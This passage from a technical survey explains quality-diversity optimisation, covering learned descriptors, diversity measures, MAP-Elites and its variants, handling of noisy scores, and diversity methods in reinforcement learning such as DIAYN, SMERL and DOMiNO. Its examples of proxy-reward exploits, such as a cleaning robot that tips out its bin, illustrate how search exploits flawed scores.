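Ding and colleagues tested a learned descriptor on a simulated robot arm, where solutions counted as different if the hand ended up in different places. They generated 1,000 judgements from the true hand positions. Counting all the solutions found during the search, the learned descriptor scored 72.5 on a QD scale of 0 to 100, compared with 74.8 for a search that used the true positions and 53.0 for the best version of AURORA. Counting only the final archive, it scored 56.4, compared with 74.8 for the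 true positions. The method still beat AURORA when a fifth of the judgements were wrong. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also reports that descriptors learned from feedback match human requirements better than those learned from data alone.

The arm experiment involved no people, so the image experiment is more informative. Ding and colleagues used 10,000 judgements from a model trained on human comparisons of images, and searched for varied pictures that matched a text prompt. They covered 100 prompts, with 50 human ratings for each. Raters preferred the varied set 58.4% of the time, against 31.9% for pictures selected only for matching the prompt, and judged it more diverse 66.7% of the time, against 24.8%. The learned descriptor evidently captured differences that people notice and like, but it would not capture an exploit that people don't notice. For example, someone comparing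 photographs of tidy rooms can't tell whether a robot cleaned the room or pushed everything under the bed.

### Labels from a language model

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley et al., 2023) uses a language model to produce the descriptor. For short opinion pieces, the model judges whether a text is positive or negative, and the log-probabilities of the two answers place the text on a scale. Equal steps on this scale do not match equal changes in meaning, so the cells are narrower towards the ends.

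For poems, GPT-4 chose the closest of five genres (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick, hymn) and the closest of five tones, which gives 25 cells. It also rated each poem from 1 to 10 and made new poems by rewriting old ones in a different genre and tone. After 200 rounds the QD score was 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written independently and 99 for repeated rewrites of one starting poem. The search still left some cells empty, including limericks. A version that told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for did better, but it was no better than asking for a new poem of a random genre and tone each time. If the user can name the categories, it is worth trying asking for them directly first.

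GPT-4 wrote, labelled and graded these poems, so the result needs checking by human readers. Bradley and colleagues ran such a check on the opinion pieces and short stories. The language model's label matched a human reader's 73% of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. When both readers agreed, the model matched them 82% of the time, or 95% if neither had called the text neutral. These labels seem good enough for sorting texts. But when the readers' own ratings and labels replaced the model's, the method's advantage over the best simple prompt almost disappeared, with the method scoring 0.772 and the prompt 0.767.

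The search also exposed weaknesses in the model's judgement. Among texts with quality scores between 0.995 and 1, a higher score no longer meant that people liked the text more. Results were worse when Bradley and colleagues replaced the questions with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and scored each text by its closeness to a target phrase. The top-scoring texts were very similar to the phrase.

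A language model's labels also cover only the axes that somebody names. When a search for stories about a spy and a politician used the choice of hero as its axis, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interact.

### Measuring the diversity of a set

Once solutions have descriptors, or at least distances between them, a single number can summarise how varied a set is. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between items $i$ and $j$ in a set of $n$. The most common measure is the mean pairwise distance,

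$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}.$$

Another is the mean nearest-neighbour distance, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{j\neq i} d_{ij}$, which averages how far each item is from the one most like it. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that estimates the effective number of distinct items. Put the similarities between items, with 1 for identical and 0 for completely different, into a matrix $K$, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. Then

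$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is $n$ if all the items are completely different and 1 if they are all identical.

In a set of four items, three are identical and the fourth is at distance 1 from them. Three of the six pairs are at distance 1 and the others at 0, so the mean pairwise distance is 0.5. The nearest-neighbour distance is 1 for the fourth item and 0 for the rest, so its mean is 0.25. Similarity here and in the table is one minus distance, so the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by four are 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, and the Vendi score is about 1.75. The table compares this set with two others.

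| Set of four | Mean pairwise distance | Mean nearest-neighbour distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical, one at distance 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs, 1 apart | 0.67 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Four distinct, all 0.4 apart | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.56 |

Mean pairwise distance and nearest-neighbour distance rank the three sets in opposite orders. Mean pairwise distance rates the four distinct items as the least diverse set, while nearest-neighbour distance gives two well-separated pairs a diversity of zero. The Vendi score gives a more sensible ranking, but it is lower for the first set than for the second because it depends on how evenly the items are spread. Someone who inspects either set to pick one member still has two options.

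Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, found similar failures in every measure they examined. With 16 points in a square, four piles of duplicates at the corners have a mean pairwise distance of 0.91, while a more even arrangement has 0.71. A search that maximises this measure will therefore push every solution to the extremes and leave the middle empty. The Vendi score can also fail. In one example with cosine similarity, moving a point away from both its neighbours lowered the score from 1.941 to 1.916, because under that similarity the score counts exactly opposite points as one.

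They proposed three requirements for a diversity measure: diversity should rise when distances rise, a duplicate should add less than a new item, and small changes in distance should have small effects. No existing measure met all three. They constructed two that do, but both take too much computation to use in practice. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) has since proved that a new measure meets the three requirements for points in Euclidean space.

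For text, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on sets in which they varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, and how different the topics were. They recommend *graph entropy*, which is computed from a graph built over the items, with the Vendi score as second choice, and advise against mean pairwise distance. No measure reliably captured all three kinds of variation with real sentences. When they switched to an embedding trained on writing style, the measures failed to capture diversity of meaning.

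The choice of distance therefore matters more than the formula. The five bin-tipping robots with different routes have a Vendi score of 5 if similarity means taking the same route, and 1 if it means doing the same thing with the dirt.

### Testing a descriptor before using it

Before starting a long search, users can test a descriptor with little computation on solutions they already know are good or bad. The bad ones could be exploits from earlier runs or a robot scripted to tip out its bin. If good and bad solutions fall in the same cells, each cell will keep the one with the higher score, which will often be the exploit. With ten of each kind, the user can count how many solutions have a nearest neighbour of their own kind. For a descriptor unrelated to the flaw, this would be about 47% (9 out of 19) on average. Good and bad solutions may also separate for an incidental reason, such as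 speed, so it helps to include pairs that differ only in the exploit, like the same route with and without tipping.

The full action sequence passes this test because it gives almost every solution its own cell. The user should therefore also check that solutions with only trivial differences land in the same cell. If the descriptor is learned from judgements, the user can also measure how accurately it predicts judgements outside its training data. In Ding and colleagues' arm experiment, this accuracy was closely related to the final QD score.

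A descriptor that separates every known exploit may still miss an unknown one. The user can get a rough idea of this risk by leaving out one known type of exploit when choosing the features, then checking whether the descriptor separates that type too.

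## Building an archive of different solutions

Once the user has chosen a descriptor, an algorithm has to fill its cells with good solutions. MAP-Elites is the standard choice, and many later methods change only one part of its basic loop.

### The MAP-Elites loop

The algorithm that Mouret and Clune introduced needs a score, a descriptor and a division of descriptor space into cells. It starts by generating some random solutions, evaluating them and placing them in their cells. Then it repeats four steps:

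1. Pick a stored solution at random, giving every filled cell the same chance.
2. Copy it and change the copy, for instance by adding small random numbers to its parameters or by mixing in parts of another stored solution.
3. Run the changed copy and measure its score and its descriptor.
4. Look up the cell for that descriptor. Store the new solution if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the elite there, which it then replaces. Otherwise discard it.

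A user can't directly construct a solution for a chosen cell, because they usually have to run a solution to learn its descriptor.

Two measures of progress are *coverage*, the share of cells that hold a solution, and the QD score, the sum of the elites' scores. The table shows a run with cleaning robots, where the descriptor is the robot's weight and the score is the amount of dirt it collects.

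| Candidate | Weight | Score | Result | Coverage | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | light | 40 | fills an empty cell | 1/3 | 40 |
| 2 | heavy | 20 | fills an empty cell | 2/3 | 60 |
| 3 | light | 35 | loses to candidate 1 | 2/3 | 60 |
| 4 | heavy | 30 | replaces candidate 2 | 2/3 | 70 |
| 5 | medium | 25 | fills an empty cell | 3/3 | 95 |

The QD score rises both when a cell gets its first solution and when an elite improves, so a single robot scoring 95 would give the same QD score as these three. It is therefore best read together with coverage. The QD score also requires that scores are never negative, since otherwise filling a cell could lower the total. Some combinations of height and weight may be impossible for any robot, so Mouret and Clune measure coverage over only the cells that can be filled. Both measures can be high for an archive full of exploits, because the scores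 are proxy rewards.

### Why solutions compete only within their cell

Candidate 5 stays in the archive with a score of 25, although the algorithm discarded candidate 3, which scored 35. If the five robots had competed for three places regardless of weight, those scoring 40, 35 and 30 would have won, and the archive would contain two light robots and no medium one.

A user might want the medium robot if light robots get stuck on rugs and heavy ones scratch the floor. It could also be an ancestor of a better solution, as Mouret and Clune found in their pattern-recognition task. They also cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches that each targeted a single cell.

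Adding a diversity bonus doesn't fix the problem if all solutions still compete with one another. An older algorithm, MOLE, had two objectives: a high score and a large distance from other solutions. The best solution yet found in a crowded, mediocre region does well on neither, so MOLE could lose the kind of improvement that MAP-Elites keeps.

MAP-Elites has no quality floor, however, so a user who wants a near-optimal set has to filter the archive afterwards.

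MAP-Elites also needs many evaluations. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) argues that elites tend to have similar parameters even when they behave very differently, which suggests moving an elite towards another elite instead of in a random direction. When each evaluation is a slow simulation, the user can train a faster model to predict the scores and run MAP-Elites on the predictions, as in *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017). The predictions are one more proxy, with errors that the search can exploit.

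### Niches without a grid

Novelty search with local competition, which Lehman and Stanley used to evolve simulated creatures, compares each solution with its 15 nearest neighbours in descriptor space instead of dividing the space into fixed cells. It rates each solution on its distance from those neighbours and on how its performance compares with theirs, then selects parents with a multi-objective ranking. It needs only a way to measure the distance between two behaviours, so it suits users who can't say in advance what range the behaviours will cover.

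The drawback is that the niches keep shifting. The search may move into a sparse region, crowd it, and then return to where it came from. Early in a run, a solution's nearest neighbours may not resemble it at all. In Mouret and Clune's preliminary data, MAP-Elites did better than novelty search with local competition on all four measures, and even random sampling filled more cells than novelty search with local competition did. They had not yet tried a wide range of settings.

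A grid becomes impractical when the descriptor has many features. *Voronoi cells* keep the number of cells fixed however many features there are. The user spreads, for example, 1,024 points over descriptor space, and each cell contains everything closer to its point than to any other. But the cells get bigger as features are added, as *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) points out. In ten dimensions, 1,024 cells give roughly the resolution of a grid that splits each feature in two. A small change to an elite then rarely produces a solution in a new cell, and very different solutions may have to compete for the same cell.

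### Better ways to vary a solution

Random changes explore poorly when the descriptor adds up many parameters. If it is the sum of 50 numbers, small random changes to them mostly cancel out, so the new solution lands near the old one and the edges of the map stay empty. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem with CMA-ME, which combines MAP-Elites with the established optimiser CMA-ES. CMA-ES draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and stretches the distribution towards the best ones, and so learns which directions are worth exploring.

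CMA-ME runs several of these clouds, called *emitters*, and puts all their candidates into one archive. An optimising emitter favours candidates with high scores. A random-direction emitter picks a random direction in descriptor space and favours candidates that go furthest along it. An improvement emitter favours candidates that improve the archive, ranking those that fill an empty cell above those that beat an existing elite. If none of its candidates improves the archive, it restarts from a random elite.

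On a test function with 100 parameters, MAP-Elites filled 15.6% of the cells, improvement emitters 20.9%, random-direction emitters 28.3% and optimising emitters 3.2%. Fontaine and colleagues then evolved small neural networks to play the card game Hearthstone, with average hand size and game length as the descriptor. After 50,000 candidates, CMA-ME with improvement emitters had filled 28.9% of the cells and MAP-Elites 21.2%. The best CMA-ME player won 64.1% of its games, against 48.6% for MAP-Elites and 43.4% for CMA-ES alone. Each run took 12 hours on a cluster of 500 processors. For solutions with a few hundred numerical parameters, CMA-ME seems clearly better than plain MAP-Elites.

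Because an improvement emitter always ranks new cells first, it can leave a promising region before it has found the best solutions there. CMA-MAE softens this by giving each cell a threshold $t$ and rewarding a candidate for the amount by which its score $f$ exceeds it. *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) gives the update after the cell accepts a candidate:

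$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha f.$$

With a threshold of 0 and $\alpha = 0.1$, a candidate scoring 80 raises the threshold only to 8. A second candidate scoring 80 in the same cell still counts as an improvement of 72, and a third as about 65. The emitter is therefore rewarded for staying in a good region for a while, but the reward shrinks as the threshold rises, which increasingly favours moving elsewhere. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) shows that $\alpha = 0$ gives CMA-ES, which ignores diversity, and that $\alpha = 1$ with a very low starting threshold gives CMA-ME. Intermediate values also help where the score is flat, because less-visited cells have lower thresholds, which draws the search towards them.

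A cell never accepts a candidate that scores below the starting threshold. But it can accept one that scores less than its best so far, so the program has to save the best solutions separately.

A full covariance matrix is too large for big neural networks. A policy with 5,702 weights would need one with over 32 million entries, so CMA-MAE needs approximations at that size. PGA-MAP-Elites uses reinforcement learning instead. It trains a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action in a given situation, and nudges a policy's weights in the direction that raises this estimate. These changes can improve a large network where random ones would mostly break it. The method requires a task that unfolds step by step, with rewards along the way.

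However, the critic learns the proxy reward. If the proxy is the dirt count, the critic's gradients will push policies in every cell towards tipping out the bin. *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes newer methods whose critics also steer policies towards chosen descriptors. These methods are worth considering when the archive has many empty cells that higher scores alone won't fill.

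### Soft quality-diversity

Any division into cells has arbitrary borders, so two nearly identical solutions count as two if a border separates them, and two quite different ones count as one if they share a large cell. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) calls this hard assignment restrictive in practice. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis propose a *soft* version without cells, in which each solution lights up the descriptor space around it, more brightly if its score is higher. The aim is to maximise the total light.

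Their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises an approximation of that total for a fixed number of solutions with scores $f_i$ and descriptors $b_i$:

$$\sum_i f_i - \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{f_i f_j}\; e^{-\lVert b_i-b_j\rVert^2/\gamma^2}.$$

The second sum penalises solutions for being close together, and a larger $\gamma$ extends the penalty to solutions that are farther apart. Two solutions that both score 100 have a combined value of nearly 200 if they are far apart and 100 if their descriptors are identical, so a copy adds nothing. Three identical solutions have a combined value of 0 when it should be 100, because the formula counts overlaps only in pairs. This error shrinks as the solutions spread out.

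Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested SQUAD on generating pictures of a film-noir detective that varied in seven features, such as pose and hair colour. It reached a QD score of 2,550, against 390 for the best competing method. On a simpler test with four features, competitors with large archives did slightly better. With 16 features, SQUAD had the highest average QD score, though its lead over a gradient-based version of CMA-MAE was not statistically significant.

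SQUAD is a good option when the descriptor has many features and the user wants a modest number of solutions. But the score and the descriptor must both be differentiable, meaning the program can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect them. This rules out many simulators and most human judgements.

### Language models that propose the variations

Random changes are nearly useless for computer code because most break the program. A language model can propose sensible edits instead, as in Google's AlphaEvolve. *RankEvolve* (Nian, Park and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source reproduction of AlphaEvolve, to improve programs that rank search results.

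The search starts from a working program, such as an implementation of BM25, a classic ranking formula. At each step it picks a parent program and builds a prompt from the parent, its detailed scores, four of the best programs so far and four random ones. The language model proposes an edit, and an evaluator runs the edited program on 12 collections of documents. The edited program then enters a MAP-Elites grid under the usual rule. The search keeps three separate populations, called islands, each with its own 12-by-12 grid. Every 20 steps, the top 15% of programs on each island migrate to the neighbouring islands.

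After 300 steps, the best program descended from BM25 scored 44.6 on the 12 collections, up from 40.3. On 16 collections that the search had never used, it scored 52.2, up from 49.8. The second test matters because a program search will find any flaws in its evaluator. Finding relevant documents among the first 100 results counted for 80% of the score, and the quality of the top ten counted for 20%. The search sometimes accepted a worse top ten in exchange for finding more relevant documents in the first 100, and on one group of unseen collections the final program's top ten was slightly worse than the original's.

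The grid's two features are code length and how much a program's text differs from other programs' text. Programs far apart on this grid may still fail on the same searches, so the grid offers little protection against a wrong reward. Nian and colleagues use the grid to stop the search from stagnating, and they report the best program found.

It is doubtful that the grid helps even with that. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (July 2026), Gupta, Lei and colleagues rebuilt OpenEvolve one component at a time and compared 30 search designs. They used four language models on three mathematical problems and generated more than 3.1 million programs in total. The baseline was a very simple search that always asked for variations of the best program so far.

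No design was significantly better than this baseline across the 12 combinations of model and problem. The most promising design picked a random earlier program as the parent 20% of the time and otherwise used the best one. It beat the baseline on a majority of the combinations in 91% of resampled comparisons, but the advantage was not significant after correction for the number of designs tested. The full OpenEvolve design, with its grid, islands and extra examples in the prompt, beat the baseline on a majority of the combinations in 3% of resampled comparisons.

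These results measure only the best single program, so they don't show whether the archive would be useful to someone choosing from it. Each design also had only five runs per combination, with models much smaller than the leading ones. Still, the results are a good reason to compare MAP-Elites with the simple baseline before adding it to a program search just to get a higher score.

Gupta and colleagues had more success when they used early results to choose which designs to continue. The ranking of scores halfway through a run was a good guide to the final ranking. They simulated starting 12 runs with different designs and cutting them to five, two and finally one, using the equivalent of five full runs in total. This gave an average score of 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the baseline and 84.54% for five different designs without pruning. The gain is small, but the method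 doesn't require knowing the best design in advance.

### When the score is noisy

MAP-Elites assumes that running a solution once gives its true score. If a sensor is imprecise or a robot starts from a slightly different position each time, the archive will favour solutions that scored high by luck. For example, suppose a cell receives 20 candidates, all with a true score of 50, and each is measured once with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 10. The archive will keep the highest measurement, which will be about 69 on average.

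The inflated score then keeps better solutions out. A candidate with a true score of 60 has to measure above 69 to get in, which happens about one time in five. Since MAP-Elites never tests an elite again, the inflated score stays in the archive until another candidate measures even higher.

Noise in the descriptor also reduces diversity. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that walks on four legs but, because of a sensor error, appears to use three. It takes the cell for three-legged walking, and no real three-legged walker is fast enough to replace it. Solutions with erratic behaviour also have an advantage, because they land in many cells by chance.

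*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) measured the damage on four simulated robot tasks by running every stored solution another 512 times and placing the solutions in a fresh archive according to their median results. On a two-legged walking task, MAP-Elites ended up with a lower corrected QD score than an archive of random solutions. The reported QD score of a noisy run therefore means little without such a correction.

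The obvious remedy is to test every candidate several times and use the average score. Testing each one four times would lower the stored score in the example from 69 to about 59, but it would also quadruple the amount of testing. Averaging worked surprisingly badly in Flageat and Cully's benchmark. It did worse than plain MAP-Elites with the smallest budget, and no better overall on two of the tasks. They suggest that repeated testing removes early, unsteady walkers that could have been the ancestors of good ones.

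It makes more sense to let new candidates in after one test and then re-test the ones in the archive. A lucky elite will usually lose its place after a few more measurements. Re-testing may also show that an elite belongs in another cell, so these methods keep reserves in each cell to replace it. Re-testing the whole archive every round gave by far the best results on the hardest task, a four-legged robot, but it is impossible when there are more solutions in the archive than tests in the budget.

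*Deep-Grid* avoids re-testing solutions. It keeps several in each cell (32 in the 2025 benchmark), and each new solution replaces one of them, whatever the old one's score. Solutions with higher scores are more likely to reproduce. One that scored well by luck is soon replaced, but a reliably good type persists because it keeps producing similar offspring that refill the cell. Deep-Grid was the best method on three of Flageat and Cully's four tasks. It struggles to converge on the very best solutions, and it fails when the descriptor noise is large compared with a cell, because the offspring then scatter across cells.

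The Extract-QD framework treats these methods as combinations of interchangeable parts. Extract-ME, a new method built with the framework, uses a quarter of each round's tests to retest stored solutions. With 128 tests per round, it generates 96 new candidates and takes 32 solutions out of the archive, mostly ones near the top of their cells, which hold up to eight solutions each. After retesting these 32, it puts them back according to all their measurements so far.

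Extract-ME matched the best existing method on each benchmark task and beat every existing method on the four-legged robot. Adding the same re-testing to PGA-MAP-Elites improved its corrected QD score on all three tasks tested, without increasing the total number of tests. Extract-ME produces a quarter fewer new candidates per round, and the evidence comes only from simulated robots, but it looks like a sensible default for a noisy problem.

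A solution that performs well on average may still fail often. One robot might walk at full speed on most runs and fall over on the rest, while a slower one never falls. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity*, argue that neither is better in itself. They score each solution's reproducibility by how much its descriptor varies between runs, and let the user state how much performance to give up for reproducibility. If the user can't decide in advance, each cell keeps several solutions with different trade-offs between the two.

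ARIA can repair an existing archive by changing the stored solutions so that they are more likely to stay in their cells and then to score well. *Don't bet on luck alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) reports that ARIA improved quality and coverage by at least 50%. It needs at least ten times as many evaluations as the other methods for noisy problems, so it is practical only when evaluations take little time or compute.

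Re-testing and reproducibility scores correct for random errors but not for a systematic flaw in the reward. A robot that tips out its bin collects a large amount of dirt every time, so it will pass every re-test. A preference for reproducible solutions may even favour it over a robot that cleans as intended, because the second robot's results depend on how dirty the house is.

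## Training several policies above a quality floor

MAP-Elites finds different policies by altering stored ones and checking which cell each result falls in. Reinforcement learning can instead train the whole set together by adding a reward for behaving differently from the other policies. That extra reward can easily fill the set with policies that are different but bad, and a quality floor is one way to prevent this.

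### Rewarding a policy for being recognisable

Many of these methods store the set of policies in a single network. The network receives a code $z$, for example a number from 1 to 5, along with the current situation, and each code is meant to select a different policy. But ordinary training doesn't force the five policies to differ, because the network can learn to act the same way whatever the code.

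Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, added a second network, the *discriminator*, which sees the states a policy visits and tries to infer the code. Their method, DIAYN, draws a random code for each episode and replaces the task reward with

$$\tilde{r} = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct code in state $s$, and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that code. With five equally likely codes, a policy earns 0 in a state where the discriminator can only guess, and $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ where it is certain of the right code. If it gives the right code a probability of only 10%, the policy loses 0.69.

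The discriminator is given states but not actions, because an outside observer cannot detect an action that changes nothing. Eysenbach and colleagues also keep the codes equally likely throughout training. An earlier method learned these probabilities and soon drew only a handful of codes, because the most distinctive policies came up more often and so got most of the training. Without any task reward, a simulated robot called the half-cheetah learned through DIAYN to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over.

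But being recognisable is a weak standard. The reward is at most $\log 5$ per step, so once the discriminator is certain, the policies earn no more of it by differing further. DIAYN also rewards each policy for acting randomly, which pushes the policies further apart, but Eysenbach and colleagues warn that a slight difference in states is enough to distinguish two policies. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) encountered this problem with robot arms in *Trajectory First*, where DIAYN's policies held their joints at different angles in free space without moving the object. Likewise, five cleaning robots that all tip out their bins could earn the full diversity reward by holding their brushes at different angles.

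### A bonus only above the floor

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, combined this reward with a task and a quality floor. Their method, SMERL, aims to solve

$$\max_\theta\; I(\tau; z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi_z) \ge R^* - \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } z.$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $R(\pi_z)$ is the return (total reward) of the policy with code $z$, and $R^*$ is the best return any policy can achieve. The mutual information $I(\tau; z)$ measures how much the path $\tau$ that a policy takes reveals about its code. In practice, SMERL trains the network on

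$$r + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}\big[R(\pi_z) \ge R^* - \varepsilon\big]\,\tilde{r},$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $\alpha$ is a weight, and the bracket equals 1 if the policy is above the floor and 0 otherwise. Kumar and colleagues estimate $R^*$ by first training an ordinary agent on the task.

Suppose the best return is 100, $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are both 10, and for simplicity the discriminator makes one guess per episode. A policy that returns 92 and is fully recognisable then scores 92 + 16 = 108, which beats a policy that returns 100 but behaves like the others. A policy that returns 88 is below the floor of 90, so it scores 88 however unusual it is. Training therefore rewards giving up some return to be different, but only down to the floor.

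When the environment changes, the user runs each policy for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return.

### What the robustness theorem guarantees

Kumar and colleagues proved that a large enough set contains the best policy for every new environment that meets two conditions:

1. The new environment's best policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the training environment.
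2. That policy behaves identically in both environments, so that it follows the same paths with the same probabilities.

Their motivating example is a walk through a forest where the shortest path takes 10 minutes and another takes 11. A tree then falls across the shorter path. If the margin is at least a minute, the longer path meets the quality floor, and walking it is the same as before. If the only other path takes an hour, it misses the floor and the first condition fails. If rain makes every path slippery, the second condition fails because the same steps no longer lead to the same place.

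In the proof, the first condition ensures that the best policy for each of these environments is near-optimal in training. Every near-optimal policy is also the best one for some environment of this kind, so a set of policies that has to work in all these environments must include every near-optimal policy. Ten left-or-right choices that barely affect the return already give 1,024 such policies, but Kumar and colleagues trained only five policies in their main experiments. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, and actions with predictable results. It gives a reason to expect SMERL to help, but doesn't guarantee that a set of practical size will be enough.

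The theorem also covers changes to the reward. Changing only the reward doesn't affect how a policy moves, so the second condition holds automatically. The first condition requires the policy that is best under the true reward to score above the quality floor on the proxy reward. An honest cleaning robot that scores 100 fails this condition if a bin-tipping robot scores 150 and the margin is 10.

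### Obstacles, forces and failed motors

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three simulated robots. A half-cheetah had to reach a goal, while a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper had to move at a target speed. After training, the researchers introduced an obstacle, a brief force on one joint, or a temporary failure of some motors. They averaged the results over three training runs.

SMERL did at least as well as ordinary training in every combination of robot and disturbance, although every method failed in most cases once the disturbance was large. Part of the advantage came from having five policies to try, since five policies trained without a diversity reward also beat a single policy everywhere except on the half-cheetah with an obstacle. SMERL's lead over those five policies is therefore a better measure of what diversity added than its lead over a single policy.

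They also tried adversarial training, in which a second agent pushes the robot while it learns. The resulting policy coped better than a single ordinary policy with forces and motor failures but worse with obstacles, perhaps because the adversary only applied forces. Adversarial training also needed five times as much data.

The table shows how the five SMERL policies from one half-cheetah run performed under forces of different sizes. Returns closer to zero are better.

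| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 700 | −1,047 | −952 | −770 | −1,759 | −914 |

Policy 5 was the best in training but the second worst at a force of 300, and policy 4, the runner-up in training, was the worst. At that force, a user who kept only policy 5 would have done much worse than one who tried all five. But with obstacles, policy 5 remained the best at every height, so trying the others would not have helped.

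With a margin of 10%, measured from policy 5, the floor would be about −80, and policy 3's return of −133 would be far below it. The gate keeps policies below the floor in the set and only withholds their diversity bonus. Policy 3 was the best of the five at forces of 500 and 700, so removing every policy below the floor would have discarded the most useful one. This is one run on one robot, but it shows that return in training can be a poor guide to which policies are worth keeping.

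These experiments mainly test changed dynamics and provide little evidence about wrong rewards. The half-cheetah's reward depends on its distance from the goal, which is still the right measure when something pushes the robot, so the user can trust the return from the trial episode. But if the reward is the dirt count, a trial of each cleaning robot will select the one that tips out its bin. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that SMERL's robustness is limited by how well the reward matches the intended behaviour.

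### DOMiNO

Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, dispense with the discriminator. They describe each policy $i$ by its average features $\psi_i$, such as the average positions and velocities of its joints over the states it visits. The diversity reward for policy $i$ is

$$r_d = \phi(s,a) \cdot (\psi_i - \psi_j),$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the features at the current step and $j$ is the policy whose average is closest to policy $i$'s. Suppose policy $i$ stands on its left leg 60% of the time and its nearest neighbour does so 40% of the time. Policy $i$ then earns 0.2 for every step on its left leg, so it learns to use that leg even more. This reward grows as the policies move apart, whereas DIAYN's levels off. A variant multiplies it by $1 - (\ell/\ell_0)^3$, where $\ell$ is the distance to the nearest policy and $\ell_0$ is a target distance. The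 reward is then zero at the target distance and pulls policies back together beyond it.

DOMiNO also requires every policy to reach a fixed fraction of the best return, such as 90%. It estimates the best return from one policy that receives only the task reward. It trains the other policies on a weighted mix of task reward and diversity reward, and adjusts the weights, known as Lagrange multipliers, during training. The weight on the task reward rises when a policy is below the floor and falls when it is above.

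With a floor of 90%, ten policies for a simulated walker learned, between them, to stand on both legs, stand on either leg, spread their legs and stamp. Zahavy and colleagues then disturbed the walker in five ways, such as temporarily disabling two joints. They ran each policy ten times, picked the best and tested it 40 more times. The chosen policy matched a single policy from ordinary training under small disturbances and earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward under large ones. As with SMERL, the selection relied on a reward that was still correct. It used 100 trials, compared with five for SMERL.

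### Adding, gating or constraining

There are several ways to combine a task reward $r$ with a diversity reward $r_d$.

| Method | Trains on, above the floor | Trains on, below the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Added bonus | $r + c\,r_d$ | $r + c\,r_d$ |
| Gate (SMERL) | $r + c\,r_d$ | $r$ |
| Reversed gate | $c\,r_d$ | $r + c\,r_d$ |
| Constraint (DOMiNO) | a mix that shifts towards $r_d$ | a mix that shifts towards $r$ |

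Adding a diversity bonus to the reward is the simplest method, but it can favour a worse policy. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying the reward by a diversity score has the same problem. Suppose actions A and B each give a reward of 1 and action C gives 0, and the score for two sampled actions is their average reward if they differ and zero if they match. A policy that picks A 90% of the time and B 10% always earns the full reward, but its average score is 0.18. A policy that picks A and B 40% of the time each and C 20% earns an average reward of only 0.8, but its average score is 0.48.

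Zahavy and colleagues compared all four methods on the standing task, with the same diversity reward and ten policies. With an added bonus, small changes in its weight made the set jump from good but similar policies to diverse but useless ones. SMERL's gate could match the constraint when well tuned, but the bonus weight that worked best for ten policies gave no diversity for other set sizes. The constraint has no such weight to tune, and lowering the floor increased diversity smoothly. The constraint seems the best starting point for a user who can't do much tuning, although the comparison comes from DOMiNO's own developers and covers one fairly easy task. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, adding the DIAYN reward was usually no better than gating it, though adding it did better on the walker with failed motors.

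The same problem occurs in image generation. *DivRL* (2026) trains a model to produce varied pictures of one subject. When trained only on a reward meant to favour pictures both varied and consistent, the model exploited it by producing random pictures that didn't match the subject. A gate that subtracts a penalty when a picture fails to preserve the subject's identity reduced this and avoided the instability of adding the two scores together.

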